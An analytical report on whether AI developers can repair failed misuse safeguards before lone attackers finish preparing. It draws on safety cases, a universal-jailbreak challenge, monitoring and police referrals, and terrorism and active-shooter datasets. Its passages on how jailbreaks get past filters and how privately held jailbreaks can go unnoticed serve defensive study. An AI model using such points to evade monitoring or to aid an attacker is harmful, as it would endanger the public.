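# How long lone attackers take to prepare, and whether AI developers respond in time

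## What is being compared: preparation time and response time

Companies that run large AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, try to keep those models from helping anyone plan or carry out violence. They train the models to refuse, filter inputs and outputs, and close the accounts of people who keep trying to get such help. They do not expect these measures to work every time. People find ways around them and sometimes publish their methods, and the company then has to fix the weakness. Part of the case for releasing a capable model therefore rests on the company doing so before anyone who exploited the weakness can do serious harm.

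The practical question is whether, if a model's defences fail today, the developer can act before someone who benefits from the failure has finished preparing an attack. Much of the worry concerns the lone attacker, someone who plans and carries out an attack without direction from a group. Such a person often has no expert to ask and so has a good deal to gain from a model that answers questions. Lone attackers are not always isolated, however. Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, studied 55 lone attackers in Europe and North America and found that 62% had contacts with radicals, extremists or terrorists.

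Developers and researchers set out this kind of reasoning in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote one for an imaginary developer and gave the developer a month to correct a dangerous failure. They call that figure arbitrary.

### Safeguards, jailbreaks and uplift

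Safeguards are a developer's measures against misuse. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, uses the word for technical measures that keep users from drawing harmful information or actions out of a model. Here it also covers account bans and reports to the police. Clymer and colleagues describe an imaginary developer with a fairly full set of safeguards. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests. One filter reads every request, another reads the request together with the answer, and either can block the exchange. The developer bans users who keep making suspicious requests and uses identity checks to make it hard for them to open new accounts. In the worst cases, a staff member reviews the record and informs the authorities.

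A jailbreak is a way of wording or presenting a request that gets past such measures. Many jailbreaks work for only one question or produce a garbled answer. A universal jailbreak gets a model to answer nearly all forbidden questions in a field, and developers fear it most because a long project keeps raising new questions. Universal jailbreaks are hard to find. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which 339 people got past an early version of its filters on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Only four of them got through all eight, after an estimated 50 hours of work on average. But once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, anyone can use it without skill.

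Uplift is the extra chance of success, or the time saved, that an attacker gains from the model. Clymer and colleagues show both by plotting a novice's chance of success against the time the novice puts in, once for a world without the model and once for a world with it. In an invented example, 200 days of work give a 2% chance without the model. With it, the same 200 days might give 6%, or the attacker might reach 2% after only 90 days. Safeguards move the second curve part of the way back toward the first, because the attacker loses time getting past filters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists tests of uplift among the priorities for biological and chemical security.

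Most of the attackers researchers have studied worked without an AI model. A model that gives real uplift shortens preparation, so a response that looks fast enough compared with past preparation times may be too slow for an attacker who uses one.

### The stages of an attack

An attack by one person has four stages. Intent is the wish to commit violence. Planning is choosing a target and working out what to do. Preparation is getting the practical means, such as weapons, money or skills. The last stage is the attack itself.

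Schuurman and colleagues draw the line between planning and preparation in the same place, but their cases suggest that the stages don't follow a fixed sequence. On average, the wish for violence appeared long before anything else, followed by practical preparation and then the choice of a target, which often came after preparation had begun. The researchers call these averages suggestive because many of the dates came from sources of uncertain accuracy.

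Preparation time here runs from the first practical step to the attack or arrest. The definition includes arrest because many plots never reach an attack. Other people stop some (foiled plots), some go wrong on the day (failed plots), and the planner gives up on others (abandoned plots). An arrest ends preparation early, so a foiled plot gives only a minimum for the time the person would have needed.

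An invented case shows how much depends on the starting point.

| Date | Event | Days before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | A man tells an online acquaintance that he wants to kill people | 303 |
| 1 September | He buys the first thing he will need | 60 |
| 3 October | An AI model whose safeguards have failed gives him a complete written plan | 28 |
| 10 October | He chooses his target | 21 |
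| 31 October | He attacks | 0 |

His preparation took ten months counted from intent, two months from the first practical step, or three weeks from the choice of target, and all three figures are correct. A developer that needed a month to respond would seem fast enough by the first two counts and too slow by the third. None of the three measures how long the developer has to respond, because its safeguards can fail at any point in the sequence, and this man had been preparing for a month before the model gave him anything.

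The start of preparation is even harder to determine when the attacker already owned the weapon. In Schuurman and colleagues' sample, only 47% of the firearms were known to have been acquired for an attack. Some people had theirs for hunting or sport, or simply liked guns. For such a person, preparation may have lasted years if counted from the purchase, or an afternoon if counted from the decision to use the gun.

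### Notice time and repair time

The developer's response time runs from when the safeguards fail to when the developer repairs the failure. It is the sum of notice time and repair time. Notice time is how long the developer takes to learn that the safeguards have failed, or that a particular user is dangerous. Repair time is how long it then takes to restore the safeguards or restrict access. Suppose that in the invented case the safeguards failed on 25 September, somebody reported the jailbreak on 9 October, and a new filter went live on 16 October. Notice time was 14 days, repair time was 7 days, and response time was 21 days.

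It is useful to separate the time taken to notice a failure from the time taken to repair it, because the two depend on different people. The developer controls most of the repair, since it can retrain a filter or, at worst, shut off access to the model. Noticing depends largely on outsiders. Anthropic pays researchers who report universal jailbreaks, runs slower and more thorough monitoring over past conversations, and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets. A jailbreak that its finder keeps private may get past all three. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely to help an attacker, who would have to find the method well before everyone hunting for rewards or publishing their tricks. That argument is reasonable, but records cannot easily test it, because a developer can measure the time to notice only for failures it eventually noticed.

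Safety cases can blur the two. In one of Clymer and colleagues' supporting claims, the month starts when the developer identifies the growing risk, but in a footnote to the same claim, the month also includes the time taken to notice it.

### Repairing the safeguard and acting on the person

Once a developer knows of a problem, it can repair the safeguard, which stops further help to everybody at once. It can also act against the person, by banning the account or reporting the user to the police.

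To work, a repair has to come before the attacker gets the help he needs from the model, and that may be long before he is ready to attack. In the invented case, the new filter went live 15 days before the attack but made no difference, because the man had had his plan since 3 October.

How long before an attack a repair must come depends on how people would use the model. Anthropic expects the weapons projects that worry it most to take weeks to months, and expects non-experts to need dozens of answers along the way. If so, a repair partway through would cut off their help before they finished. Anthropic acknowledges that a non-expert might instead get a good plan quickly and then carry it out over a longer period without the model. It had no confident view of how likely this was, and it provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis, reasoning that someone with months to spend would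 gain far more from continuing advice than from one short exchange. This is plausible for work that often fails and raises new questions each time. But Anthropic made this judgement in May 2025, after consulting experts, and a more capable model can presumably put more into a single answer.

A police report can stop an attack at any time up to the last day, however much help the attacker has already had, whereas a ban on its own only cuts off one account. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag accounts, trained staff read the conversations in context, and the company bans users for serious breaches. It tells the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

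AI developers sometimes respond in time. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) describes a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida who told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reviewed the messages and reported him to the FBI, local investigators arrested him, and he later pleaded guilty. He had also told ChatGPT that he had bought guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none. It is therefore unclear whether he had begun to prepare, and the case is better evidence that a developer can notice a threat in time than that it prevented a killing. Anthropic also reports users to the police. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling the company's chatbot, Claude, about her violent ideas. From July to September 2026, OpenAI referred over 200 cases to the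 police or similar authorities, but it gave no baseline for comparison, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*.

A developer can also notice a dangerous user in time and still fail to act effectively. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned an 18-year-old's account in June 2025. Canadian police allege that she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the following February. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that staff had reviewed the account but had not found the credible and imminent planning that the company then required before going to the police. OpenAI discovered a second account only after her name became public. It has since loosened its criteria, and O'Leary wrote that it would now report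 the first account.

Leakage means that an attacker tells or shows others, on purpose or not, that they intend violence or are preparing for it. It is common, and it tends to start early, often years before the attack. In the sample of Schuurman and colleagues, 86% had made their extremist convictions known to somebody, 58% had made others suspect that they were planning something, possibly violent, and 26% had disclosed a specific intention. Leakage can help identify a dangerous person, but it usually doesn't reveal flaws in an AI system's safeguards. It can lead to a repair only when a threat typed into a chatbot brings a reviewer to the conversation in which the safeguards failed. Otherwise it helps the police, relatives and the staff who decide on bans and referrals.

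Two things limit how AI developers can use leakage. Early leakage seldom points to an imminent attack, so a rule that requires an imminent threat discards much of the warning that leakage offers. The attackers who leak least also include some of the worst. Schuurman and colleagues name Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, and the American letter bomber Ted Kaczynski as attackers who were careful about secrecy.

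### Why the shortest preparations matter most

Whether a developer responds fast enough depends on the share of attackers who can finish preparing within its response time and the harm each of them can do. Average preparation time can hide the fastest attackers. If nine attackers prepare for 180 days and a tenth for 10 days, the average is 163 days. A developer that needs 30 days to respond is much faster than that average but too late to stop the tenth attacker. Clymer and colleagues accept that a month would be too slow if a universal jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within a few days, and they leave such fast threats as an open question. Their model also assumes that no novice succeeds at large-scale harm with less than two weeks of work, which excludes the quickest cases.

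The quickest attackers are often people who already have a gun in the house, and a chatbot adds little to what they can do. If chatbots generally give little help to attackers who prepare quickly, a late fix does less harm than the durations alone suggest. The main danger is then a short preparation that the chatbot itself made possible. Past cases cannot show how common that is, because nearly all of them predate chatbots.

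They may also be a poor guide because the strongest safeguards target weapons other than guns and explosives. Of the attackers whom Schuurman and colleagues studied, 62% chose firearms and 44% tried to build explosives. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the filters released with Claude Opus 4, the strictest to date, covered only biological weapons, though the company was considering other chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Someone planning a shooting met the model's ordinary refusals and the staff who review accounts. The company's advisers said that biological and similar projects require a lot of knowledge and skill, are prone to failure, and take a long time.

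If they are right, records of shootings and bombings understate the time a developer has, so relying on them errs on the safe side. But outsiders cannot check the estimate of weeks to months in any detail, because Anthropic withholds its threat models to avoid encouraging misuse. The shooting and bombing records are still useful for studying leakage and intervention with the person. Cases of people who have attempted a biological or chemical attack are much rarer, but they are better evidence of how long such an attempt takes.

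## Studies built from public records of lone attackers

Researchers who study how long lone attackers prepare usually start from public sources such as news reports, court papers and biographies. They code each attacker by answering the same set of questions, such as whether and when he bought a weapon or told anyone, then combine the answers in one dataset to count and take averages. The average preparation times run to many months and sometimes to years, so anyone arguing that a month is soon enough to repair a model's safeguards would cite these averages first.

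Several of the best-known datasets grew out of a single one. Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014) studied 119 lone attackers in *Bombing Alone* and concluded that their attacks were rarely sudden or impulsive and that other people generally knew of the attacker's grievance, beliefs or violent intent beforehand. Schuurman and colleagues took 43 of their 55 cases from that collection. Lindekilde, O'Connor and Schuurman (2017, in print 2019) compared 33 of the 55 in *Radicalization patterns and modes of attack planning and preparation among lone-actor terrorists*. Bouhana, Corner and colleagues (2018) added two Germans to the 55 in *Background and Preparatory Behaviours of Right-Wing Extremist Lone Actors*, and also used an updated version of the original collection, which had grown to 125 people. Because these papers share many of the same attackers, agreement between them is weaker evidence than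 agreement between independent studies would be.

### Fifty-five cases and one coder

Schuurman and colleagues ranked the 119 cases by how much information existed on planning and preparation, kept the 43 best-documented, and added eight Dutch attackers, two Canadians, an American and a Dane. For five of the Dutch cases, they read the police files and interviewed investigators and prosecutors. They could not get the police files on the other 50 for legal reasons, so they used journalism, sentencing documents, biographies and a few autobiographies. They date the sample to 1986–2015 in one part of the article and to 1978–2015 in another. Islamists made up 38% of the sample, right-wing extremists 29% and opponents of abortion 15%. Of the 55 people in the sample, 74% carried out an attack, although some of the attacks failed. The authorities arrested the others when their plans were well advanced.

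The researchers answered 198 questions about each case, all on either the motive for violence or the means to commit it. The possible answers were yes, no, unknown and does not apply. When they found something unexpected in a case, they added a question about it and went back to answer it for every other case. They recorded times in months before the attack or arrest.

The researchers had the most trouble with dates. A few sources gave the exact day, but more often a source placed an event "approximately a month before the attack" or between six and twelve months before it. When a source gave a range, the researchers always used the earliest likely date. When sources disagreed, they looked for the version that most of them gave and then considered the quality of each source, trusting a long journalistic investigation over a short anonymous news item.

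The durations come from 55 cases, all of which Schuurman coded himself. Four assistants collected information on nine of them, which he checked. Nobody coded the cases a second time, so there is no way to tell how often another careful reader would have coded them differently. In the collection of 125, three people coded each case independently, and a senior researcher settled any remaining disagreements.

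At least 71% of the 55 attackers planned their attack, if only roughly, and 11% acted spontaneously, for instance when they noticed a suitable target. Other people helped with planning in 16% of cases and with preparation in 29%. Many of the attackers who acted without help might have welcomed it from someone knowledgeable.

### What other people knew

The most encouraging findings in these datasets concern leakage. The table repeats the leakage figures for the 55 cases and adds others relevant to detection. The last column gives the share of cases in which Schuurman and colleagues found no information either way.

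| Behaviour | Share of cases | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Told others of extremist convictions | 86% | 7% |
| Let others see suspicious, possibly violent activity | 58% | 7% |
| Voiced a wish to commit some unspecified attack | about a third | 11% |
| Revealed a specific intention | 26% | 7% |
| Had contact with the authorities, for any reason, while planning or preparing | 49% | 7% |
| Were under suspicion of terrorism at that time | 27% | 11% |
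| Took steps to keep the plot secret | 26% | 18% |
| Tried to hide weapons, explosives or their components | 24% | 0% |

The missing information matters most for secrecy. The true share of attackers who tried to keep their plot secret could be anywhere from 26% to 44%, and is probably above 26%, because a careful person leaves less for a journalist or biographer to find. In more than a quarter of cases, the person carried out an attack or came close to one even though the authorities already suspected them of terrorism, so being noticed early evidently did not guarantee that anyone stepped in.

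In the 57 cases that Bouhana and colleagues used, attackers began to share their convictions an average of 75 months before the attack or arrest, and began to let slip suspicious activity 26 months before. Schuurman and colleagues report that direct threats to the intended target came much later, an average of 5.2 months before. Such a threat is a useful sign that little time is left, but few attackers make one. About seven of the 33 attackers whom Lindekilde and colleagues compared did so, which means the 5.2-month average is based on only a few people.

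How much leakage researchers find also depends on how they ask. *An exploratory analysis of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists* (2021) reports that, among the original 119 cases, family or friends knew of the specific intent to engage in terrorism in 64%, and somebody knew particulars of the preparation in 58%. For the updated collection of 125, Bouhana and colleagues give separate figures for right-wing and other attackers. Combined, these show that other people knew of the planning in about 36% of cases, and that the attacker told family members of his violent intentions in about 49%. The two collections overlap heavily, so the drop from 58% to 36% presumably comes from the wording of the questions and the way the coders applied them. Both figures suggest that leakage is common, but they are too imprecise to predict how many plots a warning system would catch.

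The 2021 analysis adds a newer sample of 31 people convicted in American courts over plots inspired by Islamic State between 2014 and 2019. Of these, 26 leaked their intentions. Only two of the 26 started an attack, compared with three of the five who did not leak. FBI agents or informants had talked with 22 of the 26 and with none of the other five. This suggests that people who leak their intentions tend to get caught.

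The sample is very small, however, and only 12 of the 31 people in it acted entirely alone. The others had one or two partners, and some of what counted as leakage was talk with supposed fellow sympathisers, which could equally be counted as planning. If people who leaked only to such sympathisers are not counted as leakers, the share falls from 84% to 71%. A more serious problem is that the sample includes only people who were convicted, so it omits anyone who died in his own attack, and those may well be the people who talked least.

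Most of the useful leakage also happens where technology companies can't see it. When attackers in the sample of 55 revealed a specific wish to do harm, 71% of the disclosures were offline. In the American sample, people who gave away details of a plot did so online in only 35% of cases, though most of those who expressed general support for Islamic State did so online. The people in these samples had no chatbots to confide in, as some attackers do now. Until there is good evidence on what attackers tell chatbots, past leakage mainly shows what relatives, acquaintances and police can notice.

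### Months before the attack

Lindekilde and colleagues compared two types of lone attacker to see whether the way people come to extremism affects how they prepare. The 23 "Autonomous" attackers were well integrated into an extremist scene, often for a long time, but chose to act alone. The 10 "Volatile" attackers moved in and out of such scenes and behaved erratically, so other extremists thought them unreliable. Seven of the ten had a history of serious crime.

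The first two columns of figures below show their results. The other two come from Bouhana and colleagues, who separated 28 right-wing attackers from the full set of 57. Each figure is the average number of months before the attack or arrest, and the groups overlap.

| Start of activity | Autonomous (23) | Volatile (10) | Right-wing (28) | All (57) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to attack | 30 | 16 | 34 | 30 |
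| Planning | 10 | 4 | 11 | 11 |
| Preparation | 48 | 4 | 23 | 47 |
| Secrecy measures | 18 | 0.1 | 23 | 15 |
| Sharing of convictions | 78 | 31 | 97 | 75 |

The Volatile attackers are the relevant group for judging whether a developer's 30-day response is fast enough. On average, they began planning and preparing about four months before their attacks, and the few who took precautions against discovery began doing so only about three days before. Despite the four-month average, Lindekilde and colleagues write that the pre-attack activities of Volatile attackers sometimes lasted only weeks or even days. They report averages without medians or individual durations, so readers cannot work out what share of lone attackers prepared in under a month.

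The quicker attackers did less harm. Attacks by Volatile people killed 2 and wounded 3.1 on average, against 10.3 killed and 53.9 wounded in attacks by Autonomous people. Much of the difference comes from two men, Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, and Eric Rudolph, whose bombings included the one at the 1996 Atlanta Olympics. The pattern still helps the developers' case somewhat, since it suggests that the people most likely to attack before developers make a repair have so far been less deadly. That could change if a chatbot gave an impulsive person skills that used to take years to acquire.

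According to the paper's text and conclusion, Volatile attackers were more likely than Autonomous ones to start planning because of a trigger event, but its table shows the opposite, with 57% of Autonomous attackers and 40% of Volatile ones. The table is almost certainly right. The text gives the counts as 13 and 4, and since there were only 10 Volatile attackers, the 13 must be Autonomous. The error doesn't affect the durations, but correcting it removes one of the findings that seemed to fit the picture of Volatile people as quick to react.

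The short preparation times of Volatile attackers may also be partly built into the category. Erratic and impulsive behaviour is part of the type's description, so a researcher placing a borderline case might lean toward "Volatile" if the person had moved quickly. The groups also differ in ideology and location. Nine of the ten Volatile attackers were Islamists, many of them in Europe, whereas the Autonomous attackers were mostly American right-wingers and opponents of abortion, who could buy guns easily. Lindekilde and colleagues argue that ideology and geography do not explain the results, but they call their findings exploratory and ran no statistical tests because the groups were so small. Although the type is described as impulsive, none of the ten Volatile attackers acted on the spur of the moment, and nine had planned at least roughly.

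### Why the averages run long

The Autonomous attackers' average preparation time of 48 months can't be taken literally. They formed the intent to attack an average of 30 months beforehand, so they would have begun preparing a year and a half before they wanted to attack anyone. The most likely explanation is that the figure includes things people did for other reasons, such as buying a gun for hunting or perhaps serving in the military. Schuurman and colleagues found that firearms and military training fell far outside the usual sequence, and attributed this to the few attackers with a military background. The two averages may also cover different people, since the researchers could date intent in some cases and preparation in others. In either case, 30 months is a better upper limit for this group than 48.

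A few very long plots push the averages up further. Going by the last two columns of the table, if all 57 cases had yielded a date, the 29 attackers who were not right-wing would have to average about 70 months of preparation for the overall average to be 47. Nine of those 29 were Volatile. If they took four months each, the other 20 would have to average about 100 months (more than eight years). This calculation is rough, since many cases surely had no usable date, but 20 ordinary plots are unlikely to have averaged eight years. More likely, a handful of people like Ted Kaczynski prepared for years, and some of the gun purchases had nothing to do with an attack.

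The rule for dates also lengthens the figures. When a source placed an event six to twelve months before the attack, the researchers entered twelve, although the midpoint is nine. If every date had been a range like this, the averages would all be a third too long, and the Volatile attackers' four months would really be three. Some dates were exact, so the true effect is smaller.

Schuurman and colleagues kept the attackers with the richest records, so their sample probably includes too many who prepared slowly. Someone who spends two years buying equipment and filling notebooks leaves far more evidence than someone who decides on Monday and attacks on Friday. The wider literature leans the same way. *Lone-Actor Terrorism*, by Kenyon, Baker-Beall and Binder, reviewed 109 studies that appeared between 2010 and 2020. Forty-nine of them were based on one or a few cases, and Anders Breivik featured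 in a fifth of those, more than anyone else. By his own account, he thought about his attack for almost a decade and planned it directly for at least a year.

Later papers also tend to exaggerate long durations. Kenyon and colleagues cite Bouhana and colleagues' paper on right-wing attackers as showing that these people generally started planning their attacks months or years earlier. Bouhana and colleagues actually found that right-wing attackers entered extremist circles and began leaking earlier than other attackers, but that their planning lasted 11 months on average, the same as for the others.

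Other errors make some of the averages too short. About a quarter of the 55 never attacked, and the count for them stops at the arrest. Early steps that investigators never discovered are missing. Nobody knows how long the people who quietly gave up had been preparing, because they leave hardly any public record. These errors seem unlikely to cancel out the ones that make the averages too long, since the authorities made the arrests late in the plots and most attackers made little effort to hide anything. Researchers at the FBI and the Secret Service can open investigators' files, so they are better placed to get the dates right.

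Bouhana and colleagues warn that information on duration was among the hardest to find, and they describe their comparison of timings as a first exploratory attempt. The datasets support the claim that most lone attackers in the public record prepared for longer than a month, but they don't support any particular number of months.

### Studies that mostly describe groups

Other often-quoted figures come from attacks by groups. In July 2008 the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, reported on a project in which a panel of experts examined 60 case studies of terrorism in the United States over 25 years. According to the report, preparation generally began less than six months before the attack, with a flurry of activity in the last day or so. This period is much shorter than 47 months, partly because the panel counted individual preparatory acts,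 such as thefts, surveillance of the target or purchases of materials, and recorded when each took place. The table gives the share of known acts that fell within each period before the attack.

| Type of group | Known acts | Last 14 days | Last 30 days | Last 3 months | Last 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International | 93 | 32% | 55% | 68% | 84% |
| Right-wing | 55 | 49% | 67% | 94% | 96% |
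| Environmental | 80 | 91% | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| Left-wing | 8 | 88% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| All | 236 | 57% | 72% | 85% | 93% |

The statement about six months describes when most of the work happened and is little guide to when the typical plot began. If an attacker made one purchase a year ahead and ran nine errands in the final week, nine-tenths of the preparation would count as late, but the plot would have lasted a year by the definition used for preparation time. Some right-wing groups took their earliest steps one to three years before the attack.

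Roughly seven in ten known preparatory acts fell in the last 30 days before an attack. If lone attackers follow the same pattern, and if they consult a chatbot mostly about the task in front of them, then a safeguard that fails a month before an attack and takes a month to repair would be broken during most of the practical work. Even a long preparation would then give little protection. Both assumptions are guesses, and the second could easily be wrong, since people may ask most of their questions early, while they are still deciding what is feasible.

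International groups prepared for 92 days on average and environmental groups for 14, but the report warns that outliers distort these averages, citing a plot against New York landmarks that lasted several years. The environmental average is also short partly because of a single network of at least 16 people known as "The Family". It carried out 21 incidents in the sample used for a follow-up study, and 85% of its known preparation took place within six days of the planned attack. Someone acting alone for the first time cannot work as quickly as a practised group repeating simple methods.

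A median is less affected by outliers than a mean, and *Sequencing Terrorists' Precursor Behaviors* (Smith, Gruenewald and colleagues, 2021) reports one for a single step, acquiring weapons or explosives. The paper uses the American Terrorism Study, a database drawn mainly from federal court records. In a preliminary look at 143 incidents, the median time from acquisition to attack was 12 days for environmental extremists and 113 days for people inspired by al-Qaeda. The researchers suspected that the sophistication of an attack matters more than the organisation behind it, and they pointed to The Family, which was large but used simple devices and needed very little time. If they are right, the kind of attack a lone person attempts would predict his preparation time better than the fact that he is alone.

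Comparisons between lone attackers and groups give different results. The 2008 report attributes the shorter preparation of right-wing and single-issue attackers to their tendency to act alone or in loose cells. *The Emergence of Lone Wolf Terrorism* (Smith, Gruenewald and colleagues, 2015) examined 268 people indicted over 264 incidents in the United States and found that lone attackers committed fewer preparatory acts than group members but went longer without arrest. Both findings could be true. Time without arrest runs from the first preparatory act until the police catch the person, and for repeat attackers it includes the years between attacks. It therefore measures how well people avoid capture and is a poor guide to how long one attack takes to prepare.

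*Pathways to Terror* (Freeman, Tucker and Merten, 2010) divides the run-up to an attack into nine phases, grouped into three stages. General planning, training and contact with other extremists mostly took place more than a year before the attack. Recruitment for the specific attack and fundraising followed, six months to a year before. Detailed planning, getting weapons, logistics and final preparations came last, typically a few months before and sometimes only weeks or days. This last stage is closest to the preparation a developer would care about, and a few months is again longer than the 30 days.

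Nearly all of the study's 23 cases, however, were the work of groups, including the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Madrid train bombings. The researchers chose cases for variety and available data, and they caution that the results are tentative. They included two school shootings, Columbine and Virginia Tech, to see whether the pattern held for attacks without a political aim. Much of the middle stage doesn't apply to lone attackers, who recruit nobody, and only 13% of the 55 cases showed any effort to raise extra money. Skipping recruitment and fundraising shortens preparation, but one person then has to do everything else. The study gives no separate timings for people acting alone, so it doesn't show which effect is larger.

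Eight of the 23 attacks were second or later attacks by the same group, and these took less time to prepare because the group already had its people and skills. A lone attacker who gets his skills from a chatbot might also prepare faster, although a chatbot can't supply money, equipment or practice.

### Attackers since 2015

Most of the 55 cases date from before 2011, when Islamic State had not yet begun urging sympathisers in the West to attack with whatever they had, and long before chatbots. Schuurman and colleagues could confirm that the attacker had looked up targets online in only 11% of the 55 cases, and had no information on another 44%. Lone attacks have become more common. According to CIDOB's *Lone-Actor terrorism in Europe*, the annual terrorism reports of Europol, the European Union's police agency, first mentioned lone attackers briefly in 2008 and included a separate section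 on them by 2012.

It is uncertain whether preparation has become shorter since then, because the newer samples lack the necessary dates. For the 31 American cases from 2014 to 2019, there are figures on leakage but none on duration. The collection of 125 people runs to 2016, but the published timings come from the older, smaller set.

The indirect evidence leans toward shorter preparation times. Lindekilde and colleagues noted that many of the jihadist attacks after 2015 would at first glance fit the Volatile pattern, whose average was four months. If such people made up a growing share of lone attackers, the overall average would fall even if no individual prepared faster. Simpler weapons would also lower the average. In the collection of 125, attackers outside the right wing used blades in about 14% of attacks, compared with 2% for right-wing attackers. In 2016, lone drivers killed 86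 people in Nice and 12 in Berlin.

The internet might have shortened preparation too. Kenyon and colleagues describe a comparison in which violent lone offenders from 2006 to 2013, both terrorists and mass murderers, were significantly more likely than those from 1990 to 2005 to have used the internet to plan their attacks. Their review also includes a study of British terrorists in which lone attackers were 2.64 times as likely as group members to learn online, evidently because they had no companions to teach them. Neither study measured whether the internet saved attackers time. Easier access to instructions might have let people finish sooner, or led them to attempt more ambitious plans that took just as long.

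## Studies from police and government case files

After a mass shooting, investigators interview the attacker's relatives and colleagues, search his computer and collect his school and employment records. Journalists see only part of this material. In the most detailed study based on investigators' files, more than half of the attackers whose preparation time researchers could determine took less than a week to prepare.

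### Sixty-three active shooters

In *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters*, Silver, Simons and Craun (2018) examined shootings in the United States between 2000 and 2013 for the FBI. The FBI defines an active shooter as someone shooting in a public place while police or bystanders can still affect the outcome. From the 160 such incidents the FBI had already listed, the researchers kept the 63 for which they could get police files with enough background on the shooter, leaving out shootings that looked spontaneous, such as fights that escalated. Two researchers separately read each file and answered 104 questions about the case. A third then read it, and the three settled their disagreements. They gave a definite answer only when the records supported one.

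Their definitions of planning and preparing are close to the ones used so far, except that planning also includes the decision to use violence. For preparing, they focused on steps that other people could have noticed, such as a visit to a gun store or a delivery of ammunition.

The researchers could date the start of planning in 34 of the 63 cases. In 26 of those (reported as 77%), the shooter had planned for a week or longer. Preparation was easier to date because it leaves receipts and witnesses. The researchers report that 21 shooters, or 46%, prepared for a week or longer, which implies that preparation could be dated in 46 cases and that 25 shooters prepared for less than a week. Four shooters planned and prepared within 24 hours.

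The share of shooters who prepared for less than a week would fall from 54% to 40% if all 17 with undated preparation had taken a week or longer, and rise to 67% if all 17 had taken less. At most 46% of the shooters whose preparation can be dated took a month or more, and the true figure is presumably lower, since some must have taken two or three weeks. The assumption that an attacker needs more than a month is therefore wrong for most active shooters.

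The researchers' choice of cases probably makes even these durations too long. Leaving out spontaneous shootings removed the fastest attackers. As in the public-record samples, choosing cases with thick files also favours people who prepared at length. The 63 shootings killed more people on average than the other 97 and were more likely to take place in schools or houses of worship. Unrecorded steps, such as a private gun purchase, shorten the measured durations.

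Preparation was quick partly because some shooters already owned guns. Of the 63 shooters, 25 legally bought a gun for the attack. Another 22 had owned one for so long that the researchers doubted they had got it for that purpose. Some of these 22 may have had little left to do except buy ammunition.

### What the files add to press reports

The U.S. Secret Service's *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023) is a useful comparison because it relies on press reports and publicly available court and police records rather than investigators' files. It covers 173 attacks by 180 people between 2016 and 2020, each of which harmed at least three people other than the attacker. A single attacker was responsible in 97% of the attacks. A newer study, announced in April 2025 (U.S. Secret Service, 2025), examines a single attack, on a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, and its connection with domestic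 violence.

The Secret Service researchers regarded all 173 attacks as deliberate, but they found information on specific preparatory steps for only 53 of them (31%). At the FBI, Silver and colleagues found some evidence of planning in all 63 of their cases. The difference in sources doesn't entirely explain the gap, since the FBI researchers had picked cases with full files. But the gap is still large enough to suggest that attacks that look unplanned in the newspapers have often been planned.

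Case files also contain more about what other people noticed. All 63 active shooters had worried someone beforehand. Among the 180 mass attackers, 69% had, though the researchers warn that the true share is probably higher because little information had come out about some of them.

In nearly half of the FBI's cases, investigators could not tell when planning began, because much of it takes place in the attacker's head. In 46% of cases, the files did not show whether the shooter had studied earlier attacks.

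According to the U.S. Secret Service, some attackers began planning years ahead, while others made their first distinct preparations on the day of the attack. A man who killed five people in a newsroom in June 2018 had considered attacking a court three years earlier and had visited the newspaper's building a year before the attack. In July 2020, two days after his laptop was stolen, a man reportedly set fire to the motel he had traced it to, killing two people.

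The study's closest measure of preparation time is the date on which attackers got their guns. The researchers could date at least one acquisition in 50 of the 126 attacks with firearms, and in 19 of the 50 (38%) it fell within a month of the attack. These dates understate preparation time for attackers who had taken earlier steps and overstate it for those who got the gun for some other reason. The 38% is a rough figure because the researchers could date acquisitions in only 40% of the firearm attacks, but it implies that a sizeable minority of attackers got their guns only shortly before they attacked.

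### Who noticed, and what they did

The FBI's other study, its Lone Offender Terrorism Report, covers people who fit the definition of a lone attacker more closely. It examines 52 attacks in the United States between 1972 and 2015, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Lone Offender* (2019). HSToday, a homeland security news site, reports that to be included, each offender had to have radicalised mostly in the United States, been the main person both planning and carrying out the attack, and acted for a social, political or ideological goal. All 52 offenders were men. Thirty-three of the attacks were fatal, killing 258 people in total.

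HSToday and Good Morning America's *FBI stresses prevention, says offenders are 'rarely completely isolated'* both concentrate on the warnings and give no planning or preparation times from the report. Good Morning America reports that bystanders had expressed concern about the offender's behaviour in all 52 cases, and that 96% of the offenders had produced writing or videos for others to see. In 25% of cases, at least one other person knew about the research, planning or preparation.

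Only the last of these figures helps much in judging whether anyone could have stopped the attack. Concern "at some point" may have arisen years earlier and been about a man's temper. Writing meant for others is a warning only if they read it before the attack, and some attackers arrange for people to find it afterwards. Among the active shooters, 30% left a statement claiming credit or explaining their motives, usually made close to the attack. Forty of the 180 mass attackers left journals, videos or notes that nobody had seen before.

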